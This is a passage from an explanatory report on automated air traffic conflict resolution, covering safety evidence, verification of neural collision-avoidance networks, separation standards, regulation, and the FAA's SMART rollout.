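Developers can respond to an assessor's criticism of a rule-based resolver by changing its rules directly, as Hawk's progress between January and August 2025 shows. After the first examinations, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft had missed their agreed exit levels, and plans that sometimes failed to account for the wider traffic. The developers changed the rules to give exit levels more priority and to look for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level. With a learned resolver, developers would have to turn such criticism into a new reward, retrain the resolver and check that nothing else had become worse.

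Optimisation works best when a requirement can be written as a clear constraint. Falcon treated the agreed exit conditions as a constraint and got full marks for coordination at its first attempt. Instructors liked its control technique less than Hawk's because it tended to choose finely optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Such paths are harder for a controller to follow and may leave less room for error.

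Learned resolvers have advantages where many aircraft interact and conditions change quickly. Once trained, they can choose an action without searching through combinations, and Aziz and Wei's resolver performed well on merging routes that were not in its training. Li and colleagues argue that optimisation becomes too slow in dense traffic, but they did not run an optimiser for comparison. No learned resolver had taken the NATS examinations when Carvell and colleagues published their results.

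Developers can combine families of algorithms. A learned resolver could propose manoeuvres while a trial-and-error program checked each one against the separation minimum, with a margin for wind and delay. In some research, a language model only ranks or filters solutions from a conventional solver, which limits the harm from a bad answer. Such a combination would still depend on the shared predictor. If the predictor underestimated B's speed by 10 knots in the opening example, both parts would accept a predicted separation of 5.1 NM when the aircraft were on course to pass 3.9 NM apart.

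## How much evidence would show that a resolver meets the standard

The main tests of the learned resolvers used 100 to 1,000 simulated runs each. Even 1,000 runs without a loss of separation would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3 runs in 1,000 lead to one. Showing that a resolver meets the usual target level of safety, 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, requires far more flying or a different kind of argument.

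### Why counting collisions takes too long

If accidents happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in n flight hours is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without an accident, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below:

upper limit = 3 / n

To bring the limit down to 5 in a billion, n has to be 600 million flight hours. A sector that averages ten aircraft around the clock collects 240 flight hours a day, so it would need more than 6,800 years. The world's jet airliners together fly about 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*), so even they would need eight years. A single accident during those hours would raise the requirement to about 950 million hours.

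Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, used this kind of arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, because the tests would take too long. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, do not remove the problem. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but thought it unlikely to be practical in every case. The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the target, and a claim of one failure per 100,000 hours needs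 only 300,000 failure-free hours.

### Counting losses of separation instead

Losses of separation are much more common than collisions, so a developer can measure their rate sooner. Suppose that 1 loss in 10,000 would end in a collision, a figure chosen only for illustration. The permitted rate of losses is then:

5 × 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

This is one loss per 20,000 flight hours. By the same rule, 60,000 flight hours without a loss would support that rate, and the ten-aircraft sector accumulates that many in 250 days.

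The resolver has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass such a test. A resolver at the limit of one loss of separation per 20,000 hours has only a 5% chance of completing 60,000 hours without a loss. A resolver ten times better has a 74% chance. A test that allows one loss has to last about 95,000 hours.

The calculation also simplifies several things:

- It treats each hour as independent, but one frozen radar feed could cause five losses in ten minutes.
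- It assumes that future traffic will resemble the test traffic. Quiet night hours say little about a stormy afternoon.
- It assumes that the software stays the same. If developers retrain a learned resolver, they have to start counting again or show that the change does not matter.
- It counts a collision as one accident. Counting two, as planners do, doubles the requirements to 1.2 billion hours without a collision or 120,000 without a loss.

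The assumed fraction of 1 in 10,000 is the weakest part. A developer might take it from records of human controllers, but TCAS was working in most of that traffic. If TCAS prevented 95% of collisions, a recorded fraction of 1 in 10,000 would correspond to 1 in 500 without it. ICAO does not count the benefit of collision avoidance when assessing separation provision, so the fraction without TCAS is the relevant one.

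A resolver may also fail in different ways from controllers. Controllers often notice a loss of separation late and then correct it, but a resolver that has dropped a pair of aircraft from its calculations will not. Suppose the two aircraft are at the same level and pass each other at a random distance within 5 NM. With the aircraft size and height overlap that ICAO used for the North Atlantic, the chance of a collision is (0.033 / 5) × 0.25, or about 1 in 600.

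Test results can suggest an even higher fraction. In the densest traffic that Li and colleagues simulated, at least 30% of the flights that lost separation went on to have a near mid-air collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1 in 10 near mid-air collisions end in contact. Combined with the 30% figure, that gives up to 3 collisions per 100 losses of separation.

| Share of losses that end in collision | Basis | Permitted rate of losses | Loss-free hours needed |
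|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Illustration | One per 20,000 hours | 60,000 |
| 1 in 600 | Overlooked pair at the same level | One per 330,000 hours | 1 million |
| 3 in 100 | Li and colleagues' densest traffic | One per 6 million hours | 18 million |

The evidence needed differs by a factor of 300 between the first row and the last, although the target is the same.

### Estimating the fraction from near misses

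Road safety researchers face the same problem, because crashes are too rare to measure at a single junction. They use surrogate measures, such as the time left before two vehicles would collide, and count how often these fall below a threshold. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that such counts identify near misses but do not show how likely a crash is. Analysts can estimate that likelihood with extreme value theory, by fitting a curve to the closest encounters and extending it to the point of contact. Researchers have done this with data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

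This method could replace the assumed fraction with one estimated from the resolver's own encounters. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) treats conflicts and collisions as points on one spectrum, but keeps the probability of a conflict distinct from that of a collision. The extrapolation works only if the worst encounters arise in the same way as the close ones. Thousands of passes at 5 to 6 NM with accurate data, for example, contain no information about what happens when the altitude reports are wrong.

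Studies of collision avoidance usually use near mid-air collisions as a surrogate for actual collisions. The limits that define them, 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, date from 1969 work by an FAA study group. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) says that the group's method and data would draw criticism today. The limits were meant for crewed aircraft and overstate the danger between two small drones.

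Some studies lower their estimated collision rate to account for TCAS or ACAS X. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), which tests learned separation for air taxis, multiplies its estimate by an assumed 0.005 for ACAS X, making collisions 200 times rarer. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest a smaller reduction for TCAS, by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft carry it and both crews respond. To judge a resolver under ICAO's rule, a developer would have to leave out any such reduction.

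### Simulating rare events

One hundred copies of a simulator, each running a sector with 20 aircraft at 1,000 times real speed, can produce 600 million flight hours in under two weeks. The resulting limit applies to the simulation, so the developer still has to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

Researchers test TCAS and ACAS X with encounter models fitted to recorded traffic. One set of American models was based on nine months of radar tracks. In these models, one statistical network generates the starting situation, and a second moves the aircraft forward step by step. The networks preserve links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

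These models suit collision avoidance better than separation. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), for example, each encounter begins three minutes before closest approach, by which time a resolver should already have acted. Radar tracks of controlled flights also reflect controllers' instructions, which a resolver would replace with its own. Developers therefore need to simulate whole sectors, starting before anyone has resolved the conflicts.

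Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Suppose a resolver fails only when the wind forecast is badly wrong, which happens in 1 encounter in 10,000. The tester simulates 10,000 encounters but gives half of them a bad forecast. If 50 of these 5,000 fail, the estimated failure rate is:

(50 / 5,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 in a million

With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 50 million encounters to see 50 failures. But to add extra wind errors instead, the tester had to know that wind was the problem. If the resolver also fails when two aircraft have similar call signs, extra wind errors will not reveal it. The cross-entropy method can automatically shift the sampling towards failures over several rounds, but it can still miss kinds of failure that don't appear in the early rounds.

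Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise and pilots' responses, and looks for the most likely sequence that causes a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a setup for ACAS X in which the failure is a near mid-air collision and the program chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generators. The program's reward adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the steps, so a failure that needs one 1-in-1,000 event scores higher than one that needs two 1-in-100 events.

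*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that researchers used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X with two and three aircraft and to search for differences between ACAS X and TCAS. They gave the results to the development team. For a resolver, the method would search for losses of separation, and the disturbances would include blocked radio calls, slow crews and outdated position data. The search gives engineers specific faults to fix, but it does not estimate how often failures occur, and finding no failures does not prove that there are none.

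### A monitor with a simple fallback

Engineers can expand the filter on a complicated resolver's instructions into a monitor that also checks for unresolved conflicts. When a check fails, a much simpler program takes over, for example by sending one aircraft to a level 1,000 ft away. The proof then has to cover only the monitor, the fallback and the aircraft's response, so engineers don't need to prove that the resolver always chooses well.

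The fallback works only if it starts in time. Airliners A and B are at the same level and due to pass 2 NM apart. They will come within 5 NM of each other 24 seconds before their closest approach. If the instruction and the crew's response take 20 seconds, and B then needs 40 seconds to descend 1,000 ft, the monitor must act at least 84 seconds before the closest approach, when A and B are still about 16 NM apart. The resolver must also leave FL 340 free for B's descent.

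*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) explains how to derive such a check from a proof. Its introductory example is one car following another. The following car may always brake fully, but it may take a gentler action only while enough distance remains. A proof shows that any driver or program that follows these rules never crashes. Software can then translate the rules into a formula that a monitor evaluates at every decision.

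Such a proof depends on its model of motion and on correct measurements, so a false altitude can make both the monitor and the resolver fail. Butler and Finelli also questioned the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Tests need to record how often the fallback takes over. If it takes over every hour, it is controlling much of the traffic, and separate evidence is needed on how it affects delay and workload.

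### What researchers proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in a range, including untested ones. Its best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the avoidance system for large uncrewed aircraft. The prototype's table of turn advisories took up more than 2 GB, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB.

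Each network covers one previous advisory and one value for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right (3° per second). The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

The networks contain 300 units each. A unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once it is clear which units output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic, which standard methods can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. The algorithm in *Reluplex* (2017) rules out large groups of combinations at once and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Researchers used it to check ten properties:

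| Required output | Inputs covered | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Much slower aircraft at least 9.2 NM away | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
| 2. "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | As for property 1 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. Not "clear of conflict" | Fast head-on aircraft, 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead | Proved for all 42 tested |
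| 4. Not "clear of conflict" | Slower aircraft flying the same way, 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead | Proved for all 42 tested |
| 5. "Strong right" | Aircraft approaching from the left, 250 to 400 ft away | Proved |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" | Aircraft 2 to 10 NM away, at least 40° off the nose | Proved |
| 7. No strong turn | Any position, with 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation | Undecided |
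| 8. "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Aircraft behind on a similar heading, after a "weak left" | Violated |
| 9. "Strong left" | Slow aircraft 2,000 to 7,000 ft ahead, after a "weak right" | Proved |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" | Aircraft 6 to 10 NM away, at least 40° off the nose | Proved |

The researchers accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which they planned to remove by retraining.

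The proofs have limited value because of the input ranges they cover. Property 3 applies to aircraft each flying faster than 960 ft per second, so from 1,800 ft they meet in less than a second. Property 5 covers aircraft at the same level that are already closer than the 500 ft limit for a near mid-air collision. In both cases the network's answer is sensible but comes too late to help much.

Verification tools have since become much faster. In 2017, property 1 alone took about four and a half days of computing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave 13 tools 186 questions combining these properties and networks, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools answered all 186, including the property 7 question that had been left open. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples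 in the other 47.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On 60 questions about image classifiers, most of them chosen to be hard, the best verifier answered 38. Verifiers can also be wrong. On the ACAS Xu questions, three of the 13 verifiers lost points for incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples. Many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them, so the answer can change for an input very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to supply a proof with each positive answer, so that others can check it.

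### From one answer to a whole encounter

All ten properties concern a single output from a network. In flight, the aircraft turns, the situation changes, and the network produces another output a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined this whole loop under very favourable assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the drone followed each advisory at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed.

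The analysis started from every possible near mid-air collision and worked backwards, second by second, to find the earlier situations that could have led to it. To keep the number of cases finite, positions, speeds and headings were rounded before being given to the networks. Within a minute, the search found a path from a safe distance to a near mid-air collision, and the original networks also failed on it when the inputs were not rounded. In another case, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the closest approach, just as the measured angle changed from −180° to 180°.

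The rounded system was safe if the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second, or about 590 to 710 knots. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Bak and Tran found another failure of the original networks just below that range, at 964 ft per second.

Bak and Tran also tried random simulation, in batches of 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same level, a batch contained about 17 failures. When the vertical distance was changing, 100 batches contained only about seven failures in total. A tester who ran one such batch would therefore have had a 93% chance of finding no failures, even though Bak and Tran had shown that the system was unsafe.

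Teuber and colleagues checked whether networks that advise climbs and descents always obeyed rules already proved to keep aircraft safe. In some scenarios, this proved the networks safe with no time limit. In others, the tool listed all the regions where the networks broke the rules. Developers could use such a list to retrain the networks or to decide where a fallback must take over.

Another approach is to correct the network's errors rather than prove it has none. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested a network on every point of a grid and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. Together, the network and the stored corrections match the original table at every grid point and need far less memory than the table. But most real positions lie between grid points, where this guarantee does not apply. The study also used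 simplified systems, and matching a table proves safety only if the table itself is safe.

A resolver would be harder to verify than these networks because it has 100 inputs instead of five, assuming five numbers for each of 20 aircraft, and because its instructions take minutes to work. It is more realistic to verify a small monitor, or limited statements such as "never clear an aircraft to an occupied level".

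### Should the separation minimum be the pass mark?

A good reason to use the prescribed minimum is that people can check the result. Two testers who have the same tracks and know which minimum applies will count the same losses of separation. The authority sets the minimum, so a developer cannot choose a convenient one, and controllers already work to it. Testers can also use it to compare resolvers directly with each other, or with human controllers handling the same traffic. A more elaborate safety score would depend on weights that someone has to choose and defend.

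The main objection is that a pass or fail at 5 NM ignores how close the aircraft came and how fast they were closing. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) uses a finer measure for drones, called the penetration integral:

severity = sum of min(1 − h/4,000, 1 − v/450) × (1 − τ/35) × Δt

Here h and v are the horizontal and vertical miss distances in feet, τ is the modified time to closest approach in seconds, and Δt is the length of each time step. A total below 2 counts as brief and harmless, and one above 10 as significant. If h is 2,000 ft, v is zero and τ stays near 14 seconds for 10 seconds, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.

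Without the time factor, a measure adapted to 5 NM would use only the current distance and the duration. A and B, crossing 2 NM apart, would then score about 18. An aircraft following another at the same speed, 4.5 NM behind it for three minutes, would also score 18, although the two are not getting any closer. With the time factor, the second pair scores zero. A resolver would need its own limits for such a measure, because the limits for drones do not carry over to airliners.

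The minimum also doesn't measure the work that a solution causes. If each solution creates 0.2 new conflicts on average, 100 original conflicts require 125 solutions, and at 0.5 they require 200. Such a resolver could keep every pair legally separated while sending crews a stream of instructions, as Carvell and colleagues' action-stacking resolver did, and leaving the next sector with a disordered queue.

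Degraded surveillance is a further gap, because the separation minimum applies to displayed positions. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes adding a bound on the position error to the required distance, so that the true distance can fall below the minimum only when the error exceeds that bound. With a 5 NM minimum and a 0.5 NM bound, the resolver would keep displayed aircraft 5.5 NM apart. If the error in their relative position exceeds 0.5 NM once in 10 million measurements, the chance of an undetected loss of separation is at most 1 in 10 million at each measurement. This calculation depends on the accuracy of the error rate, and a rate based on normal operation would not cover spoofing.

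These additional measures would cover most of what the minimum leaves out:

| Gap | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Closeness | Share of the minimum kept in each loss, and near mid-air collisions as a separate count |
| Speed of approach | Time to closest approach when separation is lost, and a severity score that includes it |
| Reliance on luck | Losses when the wind changes, the crew responds late or a radio call fails |
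| Harm caused by the resolver | Losses in traffic that would have stayed separated without its instructions |
| Knock-on conflicts | New conflicts per solution, including those in neighbouring sectors |
| Pilots' workload | Instructions and reversals per flight hour, and TCAS advisories set off by correct separation |
| Controllers' workload | Interventions per hour, radio time, and time needed to regain control after a failure |
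| Degraded surveillance | All of the above with late, missing and false positions |

Harm caused by the resolver needs to be counted separately because an average can hide it. Bak and Tran criticize the risk ratio on these grounds, because a system can prevent many near mid-air collisions and still cause others.

When a resolver is judged on more measures, a developer could offset more losses of separation with less delay or fewer instructions. Doc 4444 does not allow that exchange, which is a reason to require every resolver to meet the separation minimum and to set a separate limit for each of the other measures before testing begins. Few of those limits exist today. Authorities could get starting values by measuring how experienced controllers perform on the same simulated traffic, with the same wind errors and radar faults.

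## Approval of automated separation and who remains responsible

An automated resolver that passed every test would still need permission to control traffic, and someone would have to be responsible for its mistakes. As of December 2026, controllers are responsible for separating IFR flights, and pilots flying by sight are responsible for avoiding other aircraft. After assessing the risk and obtaining any approval its authority requires, a control centre may give its controllers software that suggests solutions. US rules provide no way for an aircraft operator to rely on software alone.

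*The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA memorandum (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), traces this gap to the flight rules. Under VFR, pilots judge whether they are "well clear" of other aircraft. Under IFR, controllers must keep aircraft measured distances apart and remain accountable even when their equipment fails. If software separated aircraft under either set of rules, a person would still be its backup, so traffic could not grow beyond what that person could handle.

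NASA's researchers therefore propose a third set of rules, called Digital Flight. The operator, the organisation that runs the flight, would become the separator and answer to the regulator for the result. Its software would find conflicts, choose solutions and send them to the flight controls. The design would not rely on a pilot or controller as a backup. The operator could buy data or computing from other firms but would remain mainly accountable.

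| What the software does | Who answers for separation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests solutions to a controller | The control service | Possible after a safety assessment |
| Issues instructions while a controller supervises | The control service | Needs a safety assessment, and Europe's detailed rules for learned systems of this kind are still a proposal |
| Separates aircraft with no human backup | The operator, under NASA's proposal | No basis for approval in US rules |

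### A permitted distance for each aircraft

A regulator needs something to measure in order to hold an operator accountable. Wing and colleagues propose a rating called Required Conflict Management Performance (RCMP), which includes a number X. In the rating's basic form, X is the smallest horizontal distance, in nautical miles, that the operator may use for a given aircraft on a given flight. An aircraft rated RCMP 2.0 could pass as close as 2.0 NM to another aircraft with the same rating. The regulator would fix the acceptable collision risk, and an operator with a better system would be allowed a smaller X for the same risk. Regulation would set the vertical minimum separately, and the memorandum uses 500 ft as an example.

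X would depend on six systems working together:

| System | Its part in separation | Existing performance standard |
|---|---|---|
| Information and connectivity | Keeps a current model of weather, airspace and terrain | None |
| Surveillance | Locates other aircraft | One for procedural separation, which allows delays of hundreds of seconds |
| Communication | Shares planned paths and ratings among operators | Required communication performance |
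| Separation automation | Predicts paths, finds conflicts and calculates new paths | None |
| Command and control link | Carries the new path to the aircraft if the software is on the ground | A proposed standard for link performance |
| Navigation | Flies the new path | Required navigation performance |

The separation automation, which resolves conflicts, is the most important component, but it has no standard of its own. Wing and colleagues suggest measuring how often it misses a conflict, reports a false one, finds a solution in time, and gives timely warning of its own failures.

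A single number is easy to use, but a larger X cannot make up for every weakness. Suppose an aircraft's onboard radar detects light aircraft without transponders only within 2 NM. Raising X from 1.0 to 3.0 would not help, because the resolver would have no data on the other aircraft until it was already too close. The memorandum acknowledges this problem, which could keep automated separation out of airspace where such aircraft fly.

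### One pair worked through

Suppose two uncrewed cargo aircraft, F and G, fly at 240 knots at the same level on tracks that cross at right angles. F is rated RCMP 1.0 and G RCMP 2.0, perhaps because G shares its planned path less often. They are due to pass 1.5 NM apart.

The larger X applies to both aircraft, so both must apply 2.0 NM, and they have a conflict. If F is due to cross second and has to give way, it must reach the crossing about 11 seconds later than planned. If G had also been rated RCMP 1.0, neither aircraft would have needed to act.

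Ratings can also change in flight. If G's control link deteriorates, the regulator could require it to temporarily use a larger X. If G's rating rises to 3.0 when the two aircraft are 2.5 NM apart, they lose separation at once, although neither has changed course. A resolver would need to predict such changes or keep extra distance to allow for them.

The permitted distance also depends on the type of traffic nearby. Near an airliner under IFR, F would use the prescribed minimum for that airspace, such as 5 NM, whatever its own rating. Near a VFR aircraft, it would use the "well clear" distance from drone standards. Two aircraft that could coordinate their manoeuvres directly might later be allowed to use the smaller of their two ratings. In the memorandum's example, a pair rated 0.1 and 0.5 would use 0.1 NM. That is 608 ft, about 100 ft more than the usual horizontal limit for a near mid-air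 collision.

Wing and colleagues suggest borrowing a 95% rule from navigation, so that aircraft would keep the required separation in 95% of cases, by a measure still to be chosen. If the measure were encounters, an aircraft with one encounter an hour could lose separation once every 20 hours and still comply, which is 1,000 times the rate of one loss per 20,000 hours in the earlier illustration. They also mention a maximum number of losses per flight hour, which would be a much sounder basis.

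The other part concerns navigation. Some approach procedures let an aircraft pass a mountain at a distance of twice its navigation rating, with no further buffer. For an aircraft rated at 1 NM, that distance is 2 NM, and the chance of it straying farther than that off course should be at most 1 in 100,000. Wing and colleagues ask whether the same 2 NM could protect two aircraft from each other, and say that answering this would require extensive analysis.

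Two aircraft can both stray from their expected positions, while a mountain is fixed. If the two aircraft's errors are independent and normally distributed, they will together use up the 2 NM about 900 times in a million. For one aircraft and a mountain, the figure is 5 in a million, so having a second aircraft instead of a mountain makes this about 180 times more likely.

### Should better automation earn a smaller distance?

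ICAO already rewards better equipment in this way. For the 1,000 ft minimum at high levels and some oceanic minima, the spacing depends on the less capable aircraft in a pair, as it would under RCMP. A smaller distance also gives operators a return on their investment. Operators with modest needs could start with simpler systems and a large X, and the regulator would judge everyone by the same method.

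Critics can answer that planners supported the change to 1,000 ft with a collision risk calculation and years of measurements, neither of which RCMP has yet. The memorandum describes the six systems only in words and leaves open whether the acceptable risk should be a fixed rate or a ratio to the risk under human control.

Supporters can fairly reply that the 5 NM radar minimum did not come from such a calculation either, and Wing and colleagues note that the risk remaining under human control is still unquantified. But a new resolver needs more evidence than the 5 NM minimum because it lacks the minimum's long record of use by controllers.

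The proposed way to build a record is to start with large separation distances where few aircraft fly, for example above FL 600, and reduce them as evidence accumulates. This limits the danger, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If a fleet flies 80,000 hours a year and each aircraft meets another once every 1,000 hours, the fleet has at most 80 encounters a year. If none led to a loss of separation, the operator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 4% of encounters lead to one. Regulators should therefore count encounters as well as flight hours before they reduce the distances.

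Small separation distances can also conflict with collision avoidance. Two aircraft keeping 1.0 NM apart at FL 350 could receive TCAS II advisories because they would be inside its 1.1 NM safety distance. Designers could modify the avoidance system for such traffic, but the smaller separation would then depend on a change to the next safety layer, and that change would need its own safety case.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since NASA's researchers would keep the IFR minima around IFR traffic. The prescribed minimum is the better standard for now for a resolver that handles airliners. The case for earned distances is stronger among uncrewed aircraft in sparse airspace, where no suitable minimum may exist and a collision would endanger fewer people.

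### What European, industry and ICAO rules demand

European rules already apply to any resolver in a control centre. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020, an air traffic service provider must notify its authority before it changes the people, procedures or equipment that deliver the service. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider has to wait for approval. The provider must argue from evidence that the service will be as safe as before, or justify any reduction. Retraining a learned resolver is another change, and the provider has to show that its argument still holds.

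The regulation does not specify what evidence would be sufficient for a component whose behaviour comes from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to fill this gap with proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

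The November 2025 proposal prepares for two levels of AI and covers systems that learn from data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). At Level 1, the system assists a person. EASA describes Level 2 as including systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. A resolver that suggests a heading to a controller would be at Level 1, and one that sends the heading to the crew while a controller watches would be at Level 2. NASA's version, with no human backup, would go beyond both. Hawk's rules are written by hand, not learned from data, so they would probably fall outside the specifications, but the rules on system changes would still apply.

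EASA's framework has four parts: an analysis of whether the system can be trusted, assurance of how developers built and trained it, human factors, and measures to reduce the risk that remains. The developer must also define the conditions in which the learned component may operate, known as its operational design domain. The tests of Aziz and Wei's resolver would support a domain of up to 20 slow aircraft with perfect position data. A jet at 480 knots or a frozen radar track would be outside it. The developer would have to show how the system detects that it has left its domain and what happens next.

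Aviación al Día mentions supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns by itself. Most of the learned resolvers tested so far used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. This training produces no set of correct answers for an assessor to check, so developers of these resolvers would need to find out early whether the specifications cover the method.

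These specifications are not yet in force. EASA (2026) still presented them as a proposed amendment in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each field of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences among the rules it intends to amend. The licensing rules matter because supervising a resolver takes different skills from directing traffic.

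Industry is writing its own standard through a joint AI working group of EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, and SAE, its American counterpart. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* names this group and lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic. The group's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, sets out a process for developing a learned component, from requirements and data through training to verification. The group was still drafting it in 2025. Even a finished standard is not binding until an authority accepts it as a way to comply with the law.

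ICAO's Doc 4444 has no separate rules for machine learning, so a learned conflict resolver is subject to the same risk assessment requirement as any other safety-significant system.

| Rule | What it demands of a learned resolver | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Doc 4444 | A safety risk assessment before use and monitoring afterwards | Applies where states have adopted it |
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Evidence that the service stays as safe as before, including after retraining | In force |
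| EASA's AI specifications | A defined operating domain, assurance of data and training, and design for human oversight | Proposed |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A documented development process that an assessor can check | No legal force by itself |

None of these rules sets a maximum rate of losses of separation for a resolver. A developer could follow an approved process and still produce a resolver that lets aircraft lose separation too often, so the authority has to set that limit as well.

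### SMART, a system already in use

The United States now uses AI in the planning layer of daily air traffic management. On 21 September 2026, the FAA launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for the airspace around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November, it announced the system's extension to all 22 en-route centers. Air Space Intelligence developed SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

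The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART predicts traffic flows from airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, and recommends routes and departure times.

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that people review each scheduling recommendation before it affects a flight. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for separation throughout.

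The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and 30 hours of flying saved in total. These figures measure efficiency but do not show how often SMART's predictions were wrong, how many recommendations managers rejected, or whether any sector became busier than planned.

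Such errors could still affect separation indirectly. If reroutes brought three extra aircraft into a sector that already had 15, the number of pairs that could meet would rise from 105 to 153. The controller would remain responsible for separating all 18 aircraft, despite not having chosen the extra traffic.

### Lawmakers' questions and the FAA's answers

More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter dated 9 October, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that safety staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. The lawmakers wanted to know:

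- whether the FAA had completed and signed a formal safety risk document, and whether it had skipped any review to meet the launch date
- how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during an outage
- what training staff had received, and whether they could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it
- whether the FAA had consulted the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA)
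- what results would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation

The letter also cited White House memorandum M-25-21, which lists AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact". Federal agencies must test such AI before use, train its operators and obtain an independent review of its impact. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as high-impact. The same questions would apply to an automated conflict resolver, along with one about its record of keeping aircraft separated.

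Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. Eleven days later, Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, reported that Beyer had nevertheless joined the call for a pause. Democrats also wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks, according to Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*.

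Bedford defended SMART as a tool for better decisions and called it "transformational" (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). The FAA's 10 November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. It came 50 days into an evaluation that the lawmakers understood would last 90 days and precede any nationwide use. The 90 days end on 20 December.

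Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop flights nationwide. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor and said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) describes a further letter, from 24 House Democrats on 24 November. They wrote that they had still received no substantive proof of validation, and asked what would keep traffic control running if SMART failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment, and requested a reply by 30 November.

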